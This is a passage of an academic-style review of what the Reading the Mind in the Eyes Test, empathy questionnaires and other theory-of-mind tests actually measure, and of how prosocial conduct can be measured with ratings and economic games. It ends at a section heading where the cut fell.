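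The RMET also tests less than its name suggests. Baron-Cohen and colleagues called it an advanced test of theory of mind, but acknowledged that it covers only the first stage, recognising the type of mental state. For example, a test-taker may recognise compassion in a woman's eyes without having to work out that she feels it over her mother's loss. The RMET does not test the kind of inference Ben made when he worked out that Ana was hiding something and believed nobody had noticed, so even a perfect score would not show that someone is good at it.

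### Whether people read the eyes or the words

Baron-Cohen and colleagues thought that people rapidly and unconsciously match the eyes in the photograph to expressions they remember. If so, people should be able to think of something close to the right word without seeing a list. In 2019, Betz, Hoemann and Barrett removed the list and asked people to describe the mental states in their own words. Higgins and colleagues report that fewer than 10% of the answers were similar in meaning to the test's correct word, and only about 40% had the same emotional tone (positive, negative or neutral). When people can see the four words, they choose the right one about 70% of the time.

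This comparison is a little harsh on the test, because people recognise many words they would not think of unprompted. But a limited active vocabulary doesn't explain why so many answers had the wrong tone. In an essay for The Transmitter, *It's past time to stop using the Reading the Mind in the Eyes Test*, Higgins and her co-authors describe a photograph that people shown it without any words rated as positive, on average. The four options are *aghast*, *baffled*, *distrustful* and *terrified*. Someone who sees a pleasant expression can still score a point by choosing *distrustful* as the least bad of the four.

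Hafner, Johnson and colleagues (2026), in *A multi-site psychometric evaluation of the Reading the Mind in the Eyes Test*, gave the RMET to 640 students at three American universities. The students also rated how familiar they were with the answer words and how well each of the four choices described its photograph. Students who were more familiar with the words scored higher. On a quarter of the items, the students as a group thought a wrong answer described the photograph about as well as the correct one, but choosing it earns no credit.

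Eddy and Hansen (2020), in *Predictors of performance on the Reading the Mind in the Eyes Test*, gave 180 students the RMET and an equally difficult version that showed cats' eyes. The students also judged people's ages from their eyes. Scores on the human and cat versions correlated strongly, even after Eddy and Hansen controlled for skill at judging age. Few people can know much about what a photographed cat was thinking, so the skill shared by the two versions may be matching words to eyes in the way that other people do. A shared skill doesn't fully explain RMET scores, though, because working memory and empathy predicted scores on the human version but not on the cat version.

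Scores may also depend on how hard people try. Ridinger and McBride (2015), in *Money Affects Theory of Mind Differently by Gender*, randomly assigned 238 students to take the RMET under one of four arrangements: no payment for right answers, 40 cents for each, a $40 prize for the best scorer in a group of four, or 40 cents for each to a charity of their choice. Compared with students of the same sex in the no-payment arrangement, women scored about 1.4 points lower when they earned 40 cents per right answer and 1.6 points lower when they competed for the prize. Men scored 2.0 points higher when they competed. Donations to charity made no clear difference to either sex's scores.

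Some of these groups were small (only 18 men earned 40 cents an answer), and the results for women barely reached statistical significance, so the exact pattern may not replicate. If it does, changing the incentive can shift scores by about 1.8 points, the gap between Cambridge students and the general public in 2001. Part of the score would then reflect how motivated people are during the test, which may be quite different from how motivated they are to notice a colleague's distress.

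### Whether the items measure one ability

Adding up 36 answers makes sense only if they measure the same thing, in which case people who get one item right should be more likely to get the others right. *A psychometric analysis of the reading the mind in the eyes test* (Olderbak, Wilhelm and colleagues, 2015) checked this with 484 people living in the United States. The average correlation between two items was .08, well below the recommended range of .15 to .50, and many pairs correlated negatively. Even for the two photographs whose right answer is *cautious*, people who got one right were only slightly more likely to get the other right (a correlation of .08).

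Factor analysis estimates how well one or more underlying attributes, called factors, can account for the correlations among items. Each item has a loading, which is its correlation with the factor. An item with a loading of .30 shares 9% of its variation with the factor (.30 squared), and the rest comes from something else.

Higgins and colleagues applied this technique to nine existing samples of 558 to 9,267 people. In the median sample, 12 of the 36 items had loadings below .30 on a single factor. One measure of fit compares the single-factor model with a model in which the items are unrelated. A good model should score at least .95, but this one scored .46 to .86. Two other measures of fit looked acceptable in seven of the samples, but these are easy to satisfy when items barely correlate, because the model then has few correlations to reproduce. At least 170 studies have divided the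 items into positive, negative and neutral ones, but a model with these three factors fitted only slightly better. Higgins and colleagues searched for other groupings and found none that was consistent across samples.

Researchers can easily miss this problem. Few studies that use the RMET report any measure of internal consistency, and those that do most often report Cronbach's alpha. If a test has *k* items and the average correlation between them is *r̄*, then

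alpha = *k* × *r̄* / (1 + (*k* − 1) × *r̄*)

Kittel, Olderbak and Wilhelm (2021), in *Sty in the Mind's Eye*, pooled the published estimates of the RMET's internal consistency and found an alpha of .73, just above the usual minimum of .70. With 36 items, an average correlation of only .07 between items is enough to produce this value. A long test can have an acceptable alpha even though its items have very little in common. *Sources of individual variability in a pragmatic reference game* (2026) reports estimates ranging from .17 to .96 across 132 studies, with 57.9% below .70.

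People who take the RMET twice tend to get similar scores, and Higgins, Ross and colleagues (2022), in *The "Reading the Mind in the Eyes" Test shows poor psychometric properties*, accept that this form of reliability is generally adequate. This suggests that the test measures something stable about the test-taker, but it doesn't establish whether that is mind-reading or another stable attribute, such as vocabulary.

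Weak items do not rule out that the test measures a single ability. The total score could still be informative even if each answer depended only a little on that ability and mostly on luck. Higgins and colleagues reply that the test is already long, at 36 items, and that its internal consistency was still below .70 in three of their nine samples. Careless participants might also have weakened the correlations, but only one of the three samples that excluded inattentive people looked clearly better than the rest.

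A shorter version of the test may be better at measuring one thing. Olderbak and colleagues selected ten items that did this adequately, and *Confirmatory factor analysis of the Brief Reading the Mind in the Eyes Test* (2022) reports strong evidence from three large samples that a ten-item version has a single factor. It is less clear what the ten items measure, because scores on Olderbak and colleagues' version were strongly related to vocabulary.

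### What the scores correlate with

Kittel and colleagues also pooled correlations between the RMET and other measures from 61 studies with 8,611 people. The third column below gives their estimates corrected for unreliability. The last column shows what a good RMET score implies about an individual, calculated by applying the bell-curve formula to the observed correlations.

| Other measure | Observed *r* | Corrected *r* | Chance that a top-half RMET scorer is in the top half on the other measure |
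|---|---|---|---|
| Emotion perception | .33 | .48 | 61% |
| Other theory-of-mind tests | .29 | .39 | 59% |
| Vocabulary | .25 | .32 | 58% |
| Cognitive empathy | .14 | .20 | 54% |
| Affective empathy | .13 | .19 | 54% |

By Campbell and Fiske's standards, this is a poor result for a test of theory of mind. The RMET should correlate strongly with other theory-of-mind tests and much less with vocabulary, but it correlates at .29 with those tests and .25 with vocabulary. Kittel and colleagues concluded that it works as a test of emotion perception instead. Its correlation with emotion perception tests is .33, which seems too close to .29 to establish that by itself. Those tests may also ask people to match words to photographed faces, as the RMET does, so part of the .33 could come from the shared method. Still, nothing in the table favors the theory-of-mind interpretation.

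The correlation with cognitive empathy is weak partly because researchers often measure cognitive empathy with questionnaires, and people may not know how well they understand others. Hafner and colleagues gave their students two such questionnaires and reported a small positive correlation between the RMET and one of them.

Baron-Cohen and colleagues found no relation between the RMET and IQ in 2001 (*r* = .09) and suggested that the test was independent of general intelligence, but they had very little data on this question. In *Eyes and IQ*, Baker, Peterson and colleagues (2014) pooled 77 correlations from 3,583 people and found an overall correlation of .24. Although they had expected verbal ability to matter most because the answers are words, non-verbal ability mattered just as much, possibly because ruling out unlikely options requires reasoning as well as vocabulary. Some of the overlap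 may be legitimate, because intelligence could help people understand one another in real life. But researchers who haven't measured intelligence can't tell whether a difference between groups' scores reflects a difference in social ability.

Some researchers use the test despite knowing about these problems. *Sources of individual variability in a pragmatic reference game* gives three reasons for using it: the RMET is the most common test of theory of mind, ordinary adults don't all score near the maximum, and an earlier study found a correlation of .49 with a task about characters in a short story. That correlation is respectable, but its 95% confidence interval runs from .28 to .68, and the pooled figure of .29 is near the bottom.

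### Why autistic people's scores do not settle the matter

The main evidence for the RMET in 2001 came from 15 autistic men. They averaged 21.9 out of 36, compared with 26.2 for the general public and 30.9 for 14 people with similar IQs. This is called known-group evidence. When a test separates two groups known to differ in an attribute, the result supports the claim that the test measures that attribute.

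Comparing groups can validate a test only if researchers already know that the groups differ in what the test is meant to measure. Baron-Cohen had proposed that autism involves a deficit in theory of mind, so he and his colleagues took autistic people's low scores as a sign that the RMET measures theory of mind. Researchers then cited the same low scores as evidence of the deficit. In The Transmitter, Higgins and her co-authors object that this is circular. They add that such circularity is common when psychologists develop new tests, and that researchers can escape it by gathering other evidence and revising the theory and the test in turn. They see little sign that anyone has done this with the RMET.

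Other explanations fit the low scores too. Many autistic people also have alexithymia, a difficulty in recognising and describing emotions. Oakley and colleagues (2016), whose work Higgins and colleagues describe in their 2022 paper, found that alexithymia predicted RMET scores better than either an autism diagnosis or the number of autistic traits. Higgins and colleagues obtained a similar result with 1,181 American adults. People with more alexithymic traits scored lower, but total scores on a questionnaire about autistic traits were unrelated to the RMET. (Two parts of that questionnaire were related to it, in opposite directions.)

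Some autistic people also find it distressing to look at eyes. In 2001 Baron-Cohen and colleagues asked the autistic men to judge the sex of the person in each of the same photographs. All of them got at least 33 out of 36 right, so they could clearly look at the pictures and follow instructions. But judging someone's sex takes only a glance, so this check does not rule out discomfort as an explanation, and it does not address alexithymia.

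People with schizophrenia, anorexia or a brain injury also tend to score lower, and these conditions can affect many abilities besides theory of mind. This uncertainty matters in practice because clinicians widely use the RMET to help diagnose autism (Young, 2025, *The 'Reading the Mind in the Eyes Test' may be less robust*).

### New populations and the multiracial version

When agreement determines the right answers, researchers need to check that people still agree in each population they test, but they rarely do. In their American sample, Higgins and colleagues found that eight of the 36 items broke at least one of the original rules. They later analysed nine samples and could apply both rules in six. In each of those six, two to four items had a foil that more than a quarter of people chose. One of the *cautious* items broke a rule in all six. On eight of the easier items, however, more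 than 75% of people chose the key in all nine samples.

The problem can be worse further from Britain. Higgins and colleagues mention a study in China in which over 60% of participants chose a foil on one item and under 30% chose the target, so the researchers changed the answer key to match. Van Staden and Callaghan (2021), in *An evaluation of the reading the mind in the eyes test's psychometric properties*, note that people from non-Western cultures score differently on the test, and that almost all the faces are White. Without evidence of measurement invariance, a difference in average scores between two countries could reflect the words, the faces or the answer key as easily as a difference in ability.

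The Multiracial Reading the Mind in the Eyes Test is a newer version meant to fix several of these faults. Its designers filmed actors of different races and ages, each holding a sheet of paper with a mental-state word on it and trying to show that state. That word became the right answer, so the answer key no longer depends only on a vote. They also removed words that the original had used for only one sex, such as *flirtatious*, and replaced difficult words with easier ones, such as *baffled* with *confused*.

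These changes make the test fairer and improve its answer key, but the key is still based on what an actor was trying to show, which may differ from how people look when they really feel, for example, confused. The designers also changed the correct answer for one item because the new answer agreed better with the rest of the test. Each item still shows a still photograph of eyes with four words, so people can still get items right by elimination. The new version also doesn't test whether people can tell what a mental state is about.

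The new test also measures much of what the original RMET does, because its designers started with 109 possible items and favoured those that correlated with the original. After accounting for random error, scores on the two tests are statistically indistinguishable. Internal consistency is also similar, at .71 for the new test and .74 for the original. This is useful for someone who needs a more inclusive replacement. But if the original measures a mixture of emotion perception, vocabulary and reasoning, the new one presumably measures much the same mixture.

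### The dispute over abandoning the test

Higgins and her colleagues examined 1,461 studies that used the RMET and looked for six kinds of validity evidence, including internal consistency, factor structure and correlations with other tests. They report in The Transmitter that 63% of the studies gave none of the six, and that the evidence in the rest was often poor. Only 13 studies examined factor structure. They concluded that researchers should stop using the test and reassess the findings based on it.

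In *How a strong measurement validity review can go astray* (*Clinical Psychology Review*), Murphy and Hall (2024) called this conclusion unwarranted. They objected that the review confused poor reporting with poor validity, since a test may be valid even when a researcher does not report validity evidence. They also thought that Higgins and colleagues had paid too much attention to factor analysis and internal consistency, and too little to how the scores relate to other measures. In their view, the evidence as a whole supports the RMET as a test of emotion recognition.

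Higgins, Kaplan and colleagues (2024), in *Why most research based on the Reading the Mind in the Eyes Test…*, replied in the same journal that their case had always rested on correlations with other measures and evidence about how people arrive at their answers, as well as on structure. They again recommended that researchers stop using the RMET to measure social cognitive ability.

Murphy and Hall are right about reporting. The 63% figure reflects how careless researchers have been, and they could be careless even with a good test. The later analysis of nine samples is stronger evidence against the RMET because Higgins and colleagues used the raw data to calculate what most of the original researchers had left out.

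The disagreement about structure is harder to resolve. Higgins and colleagues hold that a total score has no clear meaning until someone has shown what the items have in common. The title of their 2023 letter to the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* states that validating the RMET "requires an interpretable factor model". Murphy and Hall want at least as much weight on correlations with outside measures. They have a point if the only aim is prediction, since items that measure different things can still predict an outcome well. But most users of the RMET want to say that one person or group is better than another at understanding minds. For that they need to know what the score measures, and correlations of about .3 with related tests are compatible with many other explanations.

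The two sides also defend different claims. Murphy and Hall's claim about emotion recognition fits the figures from Kittel and colleagues reasonably well, and it does not require the RMET to measure theory of mind. The free-response results still count against it, because people who can recognise an emotion in a photograph should be able to say roughly what it is. The most defensible interpretation is probably that RMET scores are modestly related to emotion recognition, and that vocabulary, reasoning and effort also affect them.

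Psychologists may have kept using the test because it is convenient. In *Proxy failure and poor measurement practices in psychological science*, Higgins, Gillett and colleagues (2024) argue that making a proxy, a measurable stand-in for what researchers care about, easier to read and compare can make it less faithful to what it stands for. The RMET fits this description. It yields a single score out of 36, spreads ordinary adults across a wide range, and lets researchers compare their results with those of hundreds of earlier studies. These features make the score attractive whether or not it closely tracks people's ability to read minds.

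### What follows for kindness

Inferring from Ruth's correct answer that she will help Ana required five assumptions. The evidence on the RMET mostly concerns the first, that she read the eyes rather than working out the answer from the words, and it makes that assumption doubtful. The RMET provides almost no information about the other four, because it shows still photographs to people who have just been told to look for a mental state, and it does not measure how they feel about what they see.

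RMET scores have a correlation of only .13 with affective empathy, so they are poor predictors of feeling. Suppose affective empathy has a correlation of .25 with helping and is the only connection between RMET scores and helping. The expected correlation between the RMET and helping would then be .13 × .25, or about .03. Someone in the top half on the test would have a 51% chance of being in the top half for helping. These figures are only illustrative, and researchers can test the link directly by comparing RMET scores with how much people give.

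Baron-Cohen and colleagues designed the RMET to detect subtle difficulties in recognising mental states, not to measure kindness, so by their standards none of this is a failure. Ruth scores the point whether she means to comfort Ana or take advantage of her. A charity that ranked applicants by RMET score, or a company that cited a language model's score as a sign of good character, would be relying on a test that gives no one an opportunity to act kindly.

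## Checking what empathy questionnaires and other mind-reading tests measure

An employer who wants to know whether Ruth cares about her colleagues could ask her instead of using the photographs. Psychologists do much the same when they use empathy questionnaires. Two of the best known, the Interpersonal Reactivity Index (IRI) and the Empathy Quotient, contain quite different questions.

### What the questionnaires ask

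Davis started with more than 50 statements and gave them to 452 students. Factor analysis suggested four groups of items, which became the scales for perspective-taking, empathic concern, personal distress and fantasy. He then gave a 45-item draft to 427 more students and kept the seven statements in each group that loaded most heavily on their own factor. When 1,161 new students took the final version, the same four factors appeared in both sexes. Each scale had an alpha between .70 and .78, and scores correlated at .61 to .81 when students retook the questionnaire about two months later. Davis (1983), in *Measuring individual differences in empathy*, reported that each scale had its own pattern of relations with social functioning, self-esteem, emotionality and sensitivity to others.

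The IRI has a much cleaner structure than the RMET. Empathic concern and personal distress were almost uncorrelated (.11 for men and .01 for women), so the IRI can separate people like Tomas, who feels warmth, from people like Lena, who panics. Perspective-taking and empathic concern are harder to separate. They correlated at only about .3 in Davis's sample, but *Revisiting the Association Between Self-Reported Empathy and Behavioral Assessments of Social Cognition* (Sunahara, Rosenfield and colleagues, 2022) cites later studies with correlations of .47 to .58. A high perspective-taking score may therefore partly reflect how warm people say they are.

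Depow and Inzlicht (2025), in *How Individual Differences in Empathy Predict Moments of Empathy in Everyday Life*, point out that the IRI also has no scale for emotion sharing, which is what Omar did when his stomach tightened. Five of the seven items on empathic concern are about people in trouble or being treated badly, and the final version omits a draft item about feeling happy at a friend's good fortune. Yet Depow, Francis and Inzlicht (2021), in *The Experience of Empathy in Everyday Life*, found that people empathize with positive emotions three times as often as with negative ones.

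Baron-Cohen and Wheelwright (2004), in *The Empathy Quotient*, called the IRI the best measure so far but thought it covered too much. They argued that its items on daydreaming measure imagination and that its items on unease in emergencies may measure self-control. Their own questionnaire has 40 items on empathy and 20 filler items to distract people from the subject. A mildly empathic answer earns one point and a strongly empathic answer earns two, for a maximum of 80. They tried to separate the cognitive items from the affective ones but gave up because the two kinds of empathy occur together in most real cases.

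That may be true of most cases, but the single total has the fault that Davis criticised in earlier questionnaires, since Ruth could earn as many points for saying that she reads people well as Tomas could for saying that he feels for them. The first three statements in the Autism Research Centre's *Empathy Quotient (EQ) for Adults* (2024) are about noticing that someone wants to join a conversation, finding it hard to explain things, and enjoying caring for others. The table below sorts these statements and some IRI items by topic.

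| Statement | Questionnaire | What it asks about |
|---|---|---|
| "I can easily tell if someone else wants to enter a conversation" | Empathy Quotient | Ability |
| Finding it hard to explain things that others don't grasp first time | Empathy Quotient | Ability, but mostly at explaining |
| Finding it hard to see another person's point of view | IRI, perspective-taking | Ability |
| Trying to consider everybody's side before deciding | IRI, perspective-taking | Habit of thought |
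| "I often have tender, concerned feelings for people less fortunate than me" | IRI, empathic concern | Feeling |
| "I would describe myself as a pretty soft-hearted person" | IRI, empathic concern | Self-image |
| "I really enjoy caring for other people" | Empathy Quotient | Feeling, and by implication conduct |
| "I tend to lose control during emergencies" | IRI, personal distress | Conduct |

The perspective-taking scale mixes ability with habit. Davis himself wrote that it seemed to reflect "an ability or proclivity". Self-image can also affect answers throughout the questionnaire. Women scored higher than men on all four IRI scales, by 2.6 points out of 28 on empathic concern and by 1.2 on perspective-taking. We can't tell from the scores alone whether women feel more concern or are more willing to call themselves soft-hearted.

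The early evidence for the Empathy Quotient came largely from comparing groups. Of 90 autistic adults, 81% scored 30 or less, compared with 12% of 90 other adults of the same age and sex. As with the RMET, this difference supports the test only if we already know that autistic people have less of what it is meant to measure. Baron-Cohen and Wheelwright also planned to check the scores against a friendship questionnaire, which is also a self-report. *Empathy Measurement in Autistic and Non-autistic Adults*, a systematic review, warns of an "alarming tendency" to use empathy measures to characterise vulnerable groups before researchers have validated them sufficiently.

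### Why items about helping "predict" helping

If a questionnaire includes questions about helping, its scores will probably correlate with helping even if empathy has nothing to do with it. Suppose a questionnaire has ten items, eight about feelings and two about helping, such as "I often help colleagues who are struggling". A researcher then asks the same people how often they helped someone last month. Assume that the eight feeling items are unrelated to these reports, that each of the two helping items correlates with them at .60, and that the average correlation between any two items is .25. If the items all have the same spread, the correlation between the total score and reported helping is the sum of the ten separate correlations divided by the spread of the total:

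*r* = (2 × .60) / √(10 + 10 × 9 × .25) = 1.20 / 5.70 = .21

The researcher could then report that empathy predicts helping at .21, even though the answers about feelings did not predict it. Observing how people behave instead of asking them would keep both measures from relying on self-report, but two of the empathy items would still be about helping.

Questionnaire items about past helping need not be a problem for a charity that only wants to predict who will turn up, since past helping is a sensible guide to future helping. But they matter to anyone who claims that caring leads people to help. To test that claim, a researcher should remove the helping items and recalculate the questionnaire's correlation with helping.

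The IRI mostly avoids asking about helping. The 45-item draft included an item about feeling sad and wanting to help when seeing someone get hurt. The final version omits it, perhaps only because it loaded less heavily than other items. But the personal distress scale still includes items about going to pieces when somebody badly needs help and about being effective in emergencies (reverse-scored). If people with high distress scores help less in emergencies, part of that result comes from the wording of these items.

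Someone with a high score can also still do nothing, as Tomas did. In one example, Baron-Cohen and Wheelwright count it as sympathy when someone passes a homeless person in winter and wants to help, but decides that it would be futile and walks on.

### Whether people know how well they read others

Many researchers use questionnaires instead of testing how well people understand others, because questionnaires are easier. In *Are self-report cognitive empathy ratings valid proxies for cognitive empathy ability?* (2019), Murphy and Lilienfeld pooled 85 studies with 14,327 participants. Self-reported cognitive empathy explained only about 1% of the variation in performance on tasks that test it (a correlation of about .10). Someone whose self-rating is in the top half has about a 53% chance of performing in the top half. Self-reported affective empathy predicted performance about equally well.

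The result was similar for children and adults, for clinical and other samples, and for tasks that used one sense or several. Publication bias made little difference. Random error can't account for a correlation this low. If the questionnaires and the tasks both had a reliability of .70, correcting for it would raise the correlation only to .14. An earlier meta-analysis by Hall and colleagues, which Sunahara and colleagues cite, found an average correlation of .12.

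One explanation is that people don't know how well they read others, because few get regular feedback on their guesses about what others are thinking. Positive emotion may also lead people to overrate their empathy. *Not As Good as You Think?* reports that among 121 young adults, those who generally felt more positive emotion rated themselves as more empathic but did worse on an empathy task.

Another explanation is that the questionnaire measures willingness and the task measures capacity. If Ben seldom bothers to consider other people's views but does it well when a psychologist tells him to, he will score low on perspective-taking and high on the task, and both scores will be right. But if this were the whole explanation, items directly about ability should predict performance better than items about habits. According to Sunahara and colleagues, Murphy and Lilienfeld found that they did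 not, which suggests that lack of insight is at least part of the answer.

Sunahara and colleagues looked for relations between self-reported empathy and performance that the averages might have hidden. In three studies with 2,376 participants, they measured perspective-taking separately from the tendency to catch positive or negative emotions, and used tasks ranging from recognising expressions to following someone's changing feelings. They found little evidence that any of the self-reports predicted performance. Alexithymia was more closely related to performance, as in the studies of the RMET. Alexithymia scores usually come from questionnaires too, so people's descriptions of themselves can be informative, but they seem to be least informative about how well people read others.

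The lack of correlation may also be partly due to the tasks. Many tests of mind-reading are poor, and even an accurate questionnaire could fail to correlate with a poor test.

### The other theory-of-mind tests

Apart from the RMET, the most common tests for adults use short stories. In the Strange Stories task, a character says something that isn't literally true, and the test-taker explains why. In the Faux Pas test, someone makes a tactless remark without realising it. In the Hinting task, a character drops a hint, such as remarking that the office is very warm, and the test-taker says what the character really means.

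Yeung, Apperly and Devine (2023), in *Measures of individual differences in adult theory of mind*, reviewed 273 studies and found 75 different measures. Where figures were available, about half of the measures had a ceiling effect, meaning that typical scores were above 85% of the maximum and the test could hardly distinguish between people. Adults averaged 87% on the Strange Stories and 86% on the Faux Pas test. If nearly everyone gets nearly everything right, the remaining differences may come from momentary inattention, and the scores can't correlate strongly with anything.

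Such tests are easy partly because researchers designed 43 of the 75 to detect differences between groups, such as people with and without a diagnosis. A test does this best when people within each group score alike, whereas an employer comparing two applicants needs a test on which individuals score differently.

Yeung and colleagues found no reliability information for 30 of the measures. Only six had evidence on whether people get similar scores when they retake the test. The Hinting task is slightly harder than the Strange Stories (adults average 81%), but its mean alpha was only .55. Researchers also changed the scoring or format between studies, so evidence from one version may not apply to the next.

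There was even less evidence that the scores matter outside the laboratory. Only nine of the 75 measures had any evidence on social functioning or outcomes such as the quality of people's relationships. For the eight most common tests, Yeung and colleagues found nine relevant results, four of them positive. Most researchers never checked, so the tests may still be useful, but very little evidence supports using them to judge character.

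The tests don't correlate well with one another either. Yeung and colleagues set a lenient standard, a correlation of at least .19, and used the highest figure when a study reported several. Even so, 30 of 93 comparisons fell below it. Poor reliability and ceiling effects could explain some of these failures. Theory of mind may also be several abilities, so that someone who is good at spotting sarcasm may be average at working out what others know.

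A few tests measure how readily people think about minds rather than how accurately. In the Spontaneous Theory of Mind Protocol, people describe what happens in a video, and the score is the proportion of their statements that mention what characters think or feel. In two studies, its correlations with the RMET were slightly negative, from −.16 to −.115. This is weak evidence because the RMET is flawed, but it is consistent with willingness and capacity being separate, and it doesn't rely on self-report.

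Measures of "mentalizing" also differ in what they cover. *Measurement of mentalizing* (2025) reviewed 57 text-based measures and classified them with a framework of 18 components. No two measures covered the same components and relationships. Fifty-two covered how people think about their own minds, and 33 covered how they think about unspecified, hypothetical other people. Raters who used the framework agreed 75% of the time, so it was often unclear even to specialists what a measure covered. A high "mentalizing" score may mean that someone understands their own moods, which wouldn't show whether they will notice another person's.

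### Attempts at realism

Empathic-accuracy tasks avoid one of the RMET's worst problems, which is that nobody knows what the people in the photographs were feeling. A researcher films someone talking, then plays the film back and asks the speaker what they were thinking or feeling at various moments. Other people watch the same film and try to infer the speaker's thoughts or feelings at those moments. The closer their answers are to the speaker's account, the higher they score.

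The correct answers now come from the person whose thoughts and feelings are being judged. They are still imperfect, because speakers may forget, misunderstand or hide what they felt. Scores also depend on how openly the speaker shows emotion, and a viewer can do well by guessing what most people would feel in that situation. Accuracy is also not always good for a relationship. Sunahara and colleagues cite evidence that couples who read each other less accurately during conflict were more satisfied.

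In the Movie for the Assessment of Social Cognition (MASC), people watch a film about a dinner and answer multiple-choice questions about what the characters think, feel or intend. Wrong answers can show whether someone read too much into a scene or too little. Adults average 74%, which leaves room for scores to vary, and the mean alpha is .76. These figures are among the best in Yeung and colleagues' review, but they come from only a few studies. The characters are middle-class Germans in their thirties, and viewers elsewhere usually watch a dubbed version, so Yeung and colleagues doubt whether the test works the same way for everyone.

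In the EmpaToM, people watch short videos in which someone tells an upsetting or neutral personal story. After each video, they rate how they feel and how much compassion they have for the speaker, then answer a question that requires either working out what the speaker thinks or only factual reasoning. Researchers can therefore compare feeling, compassion and understanding in response to the same person, which is difficult with separate tests. The compassion score is still a self-report, but people give it seconds after the video instead of judging how compassionate they are in general.

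All three tasks resemble Ana's meeting more than a photograph of eyes does. But viewers know they are supposed to understand someone, and they can't help the person on the screen, so they go on to the next clip whether they feel great compassion or none.

### Whether questionnaire scores show up in daily life

Depow and Inzlicht tested whether people who score high on empathy questionnaires have more empathic experiences in an ordinary week. They used data from 246 American adults, chosen to match the population on characteristics such as age, sex, income and education. The participants completed the IRI and several other measures, and then an app prompted them seven times a day for a week. Each time, they reported whether they had had an opportunity to empathize in the last 15 minutes. If so, they said whether they had empathized and, if they had, how much they had shared the other person's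 emotion, taken their perspective and felt compassion. The participants completed 7,343 surveys in total, about 30 each.

| Experience in daily life | Related IRI scale | *r* | Variation explained by all the trait measures together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noticing an opportunity | Fantasy | .11 | 7% |
| Deciding to empathize | Empathic concern | .30 | 13% |
| Compassion | Empathic concern | .37 | 7% |
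| Taking the person's perspective | Perspective-taking | .26 | 4% |
| Sharing the emotion | Perspective-taking | .22 | 3% |
| Personal distress | Personal distress | .12 | 7% |
| Confidence and ease when empathizing | Empathic concern | .38 | 15% |

(Squaring .37 doesn't give 7%, because the correlations mainly reflect differences between people, while the percentages are shares of all the variation, including the ups and downs of each person's week.)

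Empathic concern correlated fairly well with compassion, at .37. This matches the strongest result for the Big Five, the standard set of broad personality traits, when researchers compare a trait with a single report of the matching state. The personal distress scale did badly, since its correlation of .12 could easily be due to chance. Whether the other person's emotion was positive or negative explained 27% of the variation in distress, far more than all the trait measures did.

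The researchers preregistered the study, recording their hypotheses before the analysis. But their main hypothesis was only that trait empathy would predict empathy in daily life, which they acknowledge left them a lot of flexibility. They dealt with this by testing every combination of measures and adjusting for the number of tests.

A bigger limitation is that both sets of measures were self-reports, so the shared method could account for part of the correlations. The trait measures best explained how confident people felt and how easy they found it to empathize, as we would expect if the questionnaires partly measure self-image. The results support the claim that people who score high on concern tend to report more concern, but the study did not measure whether they were kinder. In the same sample, Depow and colleagues had found that everyday opportunities to empathize were associated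 with prosocial behaviour, while questionnaire scores were not.

The table below gives the most defensible reading of each test.

| Test | What it most plausibly measures | Main threat to validity |
|---|---|---|
| IRI, empathic concern | How much warmth people say they feel for others in trouble | Self-image and the wish to look good |
| IRI, perspective-taking | How often people say they consider other views | Almost no relation to skill; overlap with concern |
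| IRI, personal distress | How badly people say they cope with emergencies | Weak relation to distress in daily life; items that imply failure to help |
| IRI, fantasy | Absorption in stories and daydreams | Most items are about fictional characters |
| Empathy Quotient | A general view of oneself as socially skilled and caring | One total for ability, feeling and conduct |
| RMET | Modest skill at recognising emotion, plus vocabulary and reasoning | People can choose the answer from the words |
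| Strange Stories and Faux Pas | Basic understanding of why people say what they say | Too easy for most adults |
| Hinting task | Understanding of indirect requests | Low internal consistency |
| MASC | Following what people think and feel in a social scene | Few studies; one cultural setting |
| Empathic-accuracy tasks | Agreement with a speaker's own account of their thoughts or feelings | Depends on the speaker; guessing what is typical |
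| EmpaToM | Understanding of a speaker, and feelings reported on the spot | Few studies; compassion is still a self-report |

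## Choosing a measure of prosocial conduct

None of these tests shows whether a person would help someone else. To check whether a score predicts helping, researchers need a criterion, which is a separate record of how people treat others. Every criterion they could use has its own faults.

The choice of measure can reverse which group appears more prosocial. Böckler, Tusche and Singer (2016), in *The Structure of Human Prosociality*, gave 329 adults 14 measures of prosocial behaviour, including questionnaires, games for real money and donations to charity. Among the 187 people in their first sample, women scored higher than men on self-reported prosociality (*r* = .30) but lower on a group of measures made up mostly of costly choices (*r* = −.23).

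### Asking people, or asking those who know them

Self-reported helping is the cheapest criterion to collect. It can cover many years, and it includes acts that nobody else sees, such as sitting up with a sick neighbour. But if the test is also a questionnaire, the two measures share a method. Some scales also mix what people have done with what they think they would do. On one scale of "help giving", respondents report whether they would probably risk their lives for strangers in an emergency, although few of them have faced that situation.

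Ratings by teachers or peers avoid self-flattery and draw on many occasions. However, raters tend to let their general impression of a person colour every rating, as the schoolchildren in the 1934 study did. A teacher may also mistake obedience for helpfulness and rarely sees what happens in the playground. Ratings are most useful when they come from several people who know the person in different settings and haven't seen the test score.

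### Games for money

Economists prefer to watch people divide money. The sums below for the dictator, ultimatum and public goods games come from one set of studies, which the next part describes. The sums for the trust game are illustrative.

| Game | How it works | Example | Another explanation for the choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dictator | One player gets $10.70 and may share it with a stranger, who has no say | A player who gives $3 keeps $7.70 | Doing what the researcher seems to expect |
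| Ultimatum | One player has $9.50 and makes an offer, and if the other rejects it, both get nothing | An offer of $2.90 leaves the proposer $6.60 if the other player accepts | A generous offer may come from fear of rejection, and a rejection from anger |
| Trust | One player sends money, the amount triples, and the receiver may return some | A player with €10 sends €4, the receiver gets €12 and returns €6, and the sender ends with €12 | Sending may be a gamble on a profit |
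| Public goods | Four players get $5 each and may pay into a pot, which triples and is split equally | If all pay in, each gets $15. If one pays nothing, that player ends with $16.25 and the others with $11.25 | Keeping the money may come from distrust |

Economic games have advantages over questionnaires. Everyone faces the same choice, the researcher records what they do, and generosity can cost them real money. Players usually play once with an anonymous stranger, so they can't expect a favour in return.

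The dictator game is the easiest to interpret as a measure of giving, because the recipient can neither retaliate nor repay. The ultimatum game measures something different in each role. A player who rejects an offer of $2.90 gives up that sum to take $6.60 away from the proposer, and researchers usually treat this as punishment. Böckler and colleagues tried to separate trust from a taste for gambling in the trust game. They had people also invest with a computer, then subtracted that amount from what the same people had sent to a person.

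Choices in such artificial settings may have little to do with conduct elsewhere. In *On the External Validity of Social Preference Games*, Galizzi and Navarro-Martinez (2019) compared people's choices in several games with their behaviour in the field and in the past, and found that the games explained both poorly. They also pooled earlier studies, in which the average correlation between laboratory and field behaviour was .14 and only 39.7% of the correlations were statistically significant.

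### Whether people do what they say

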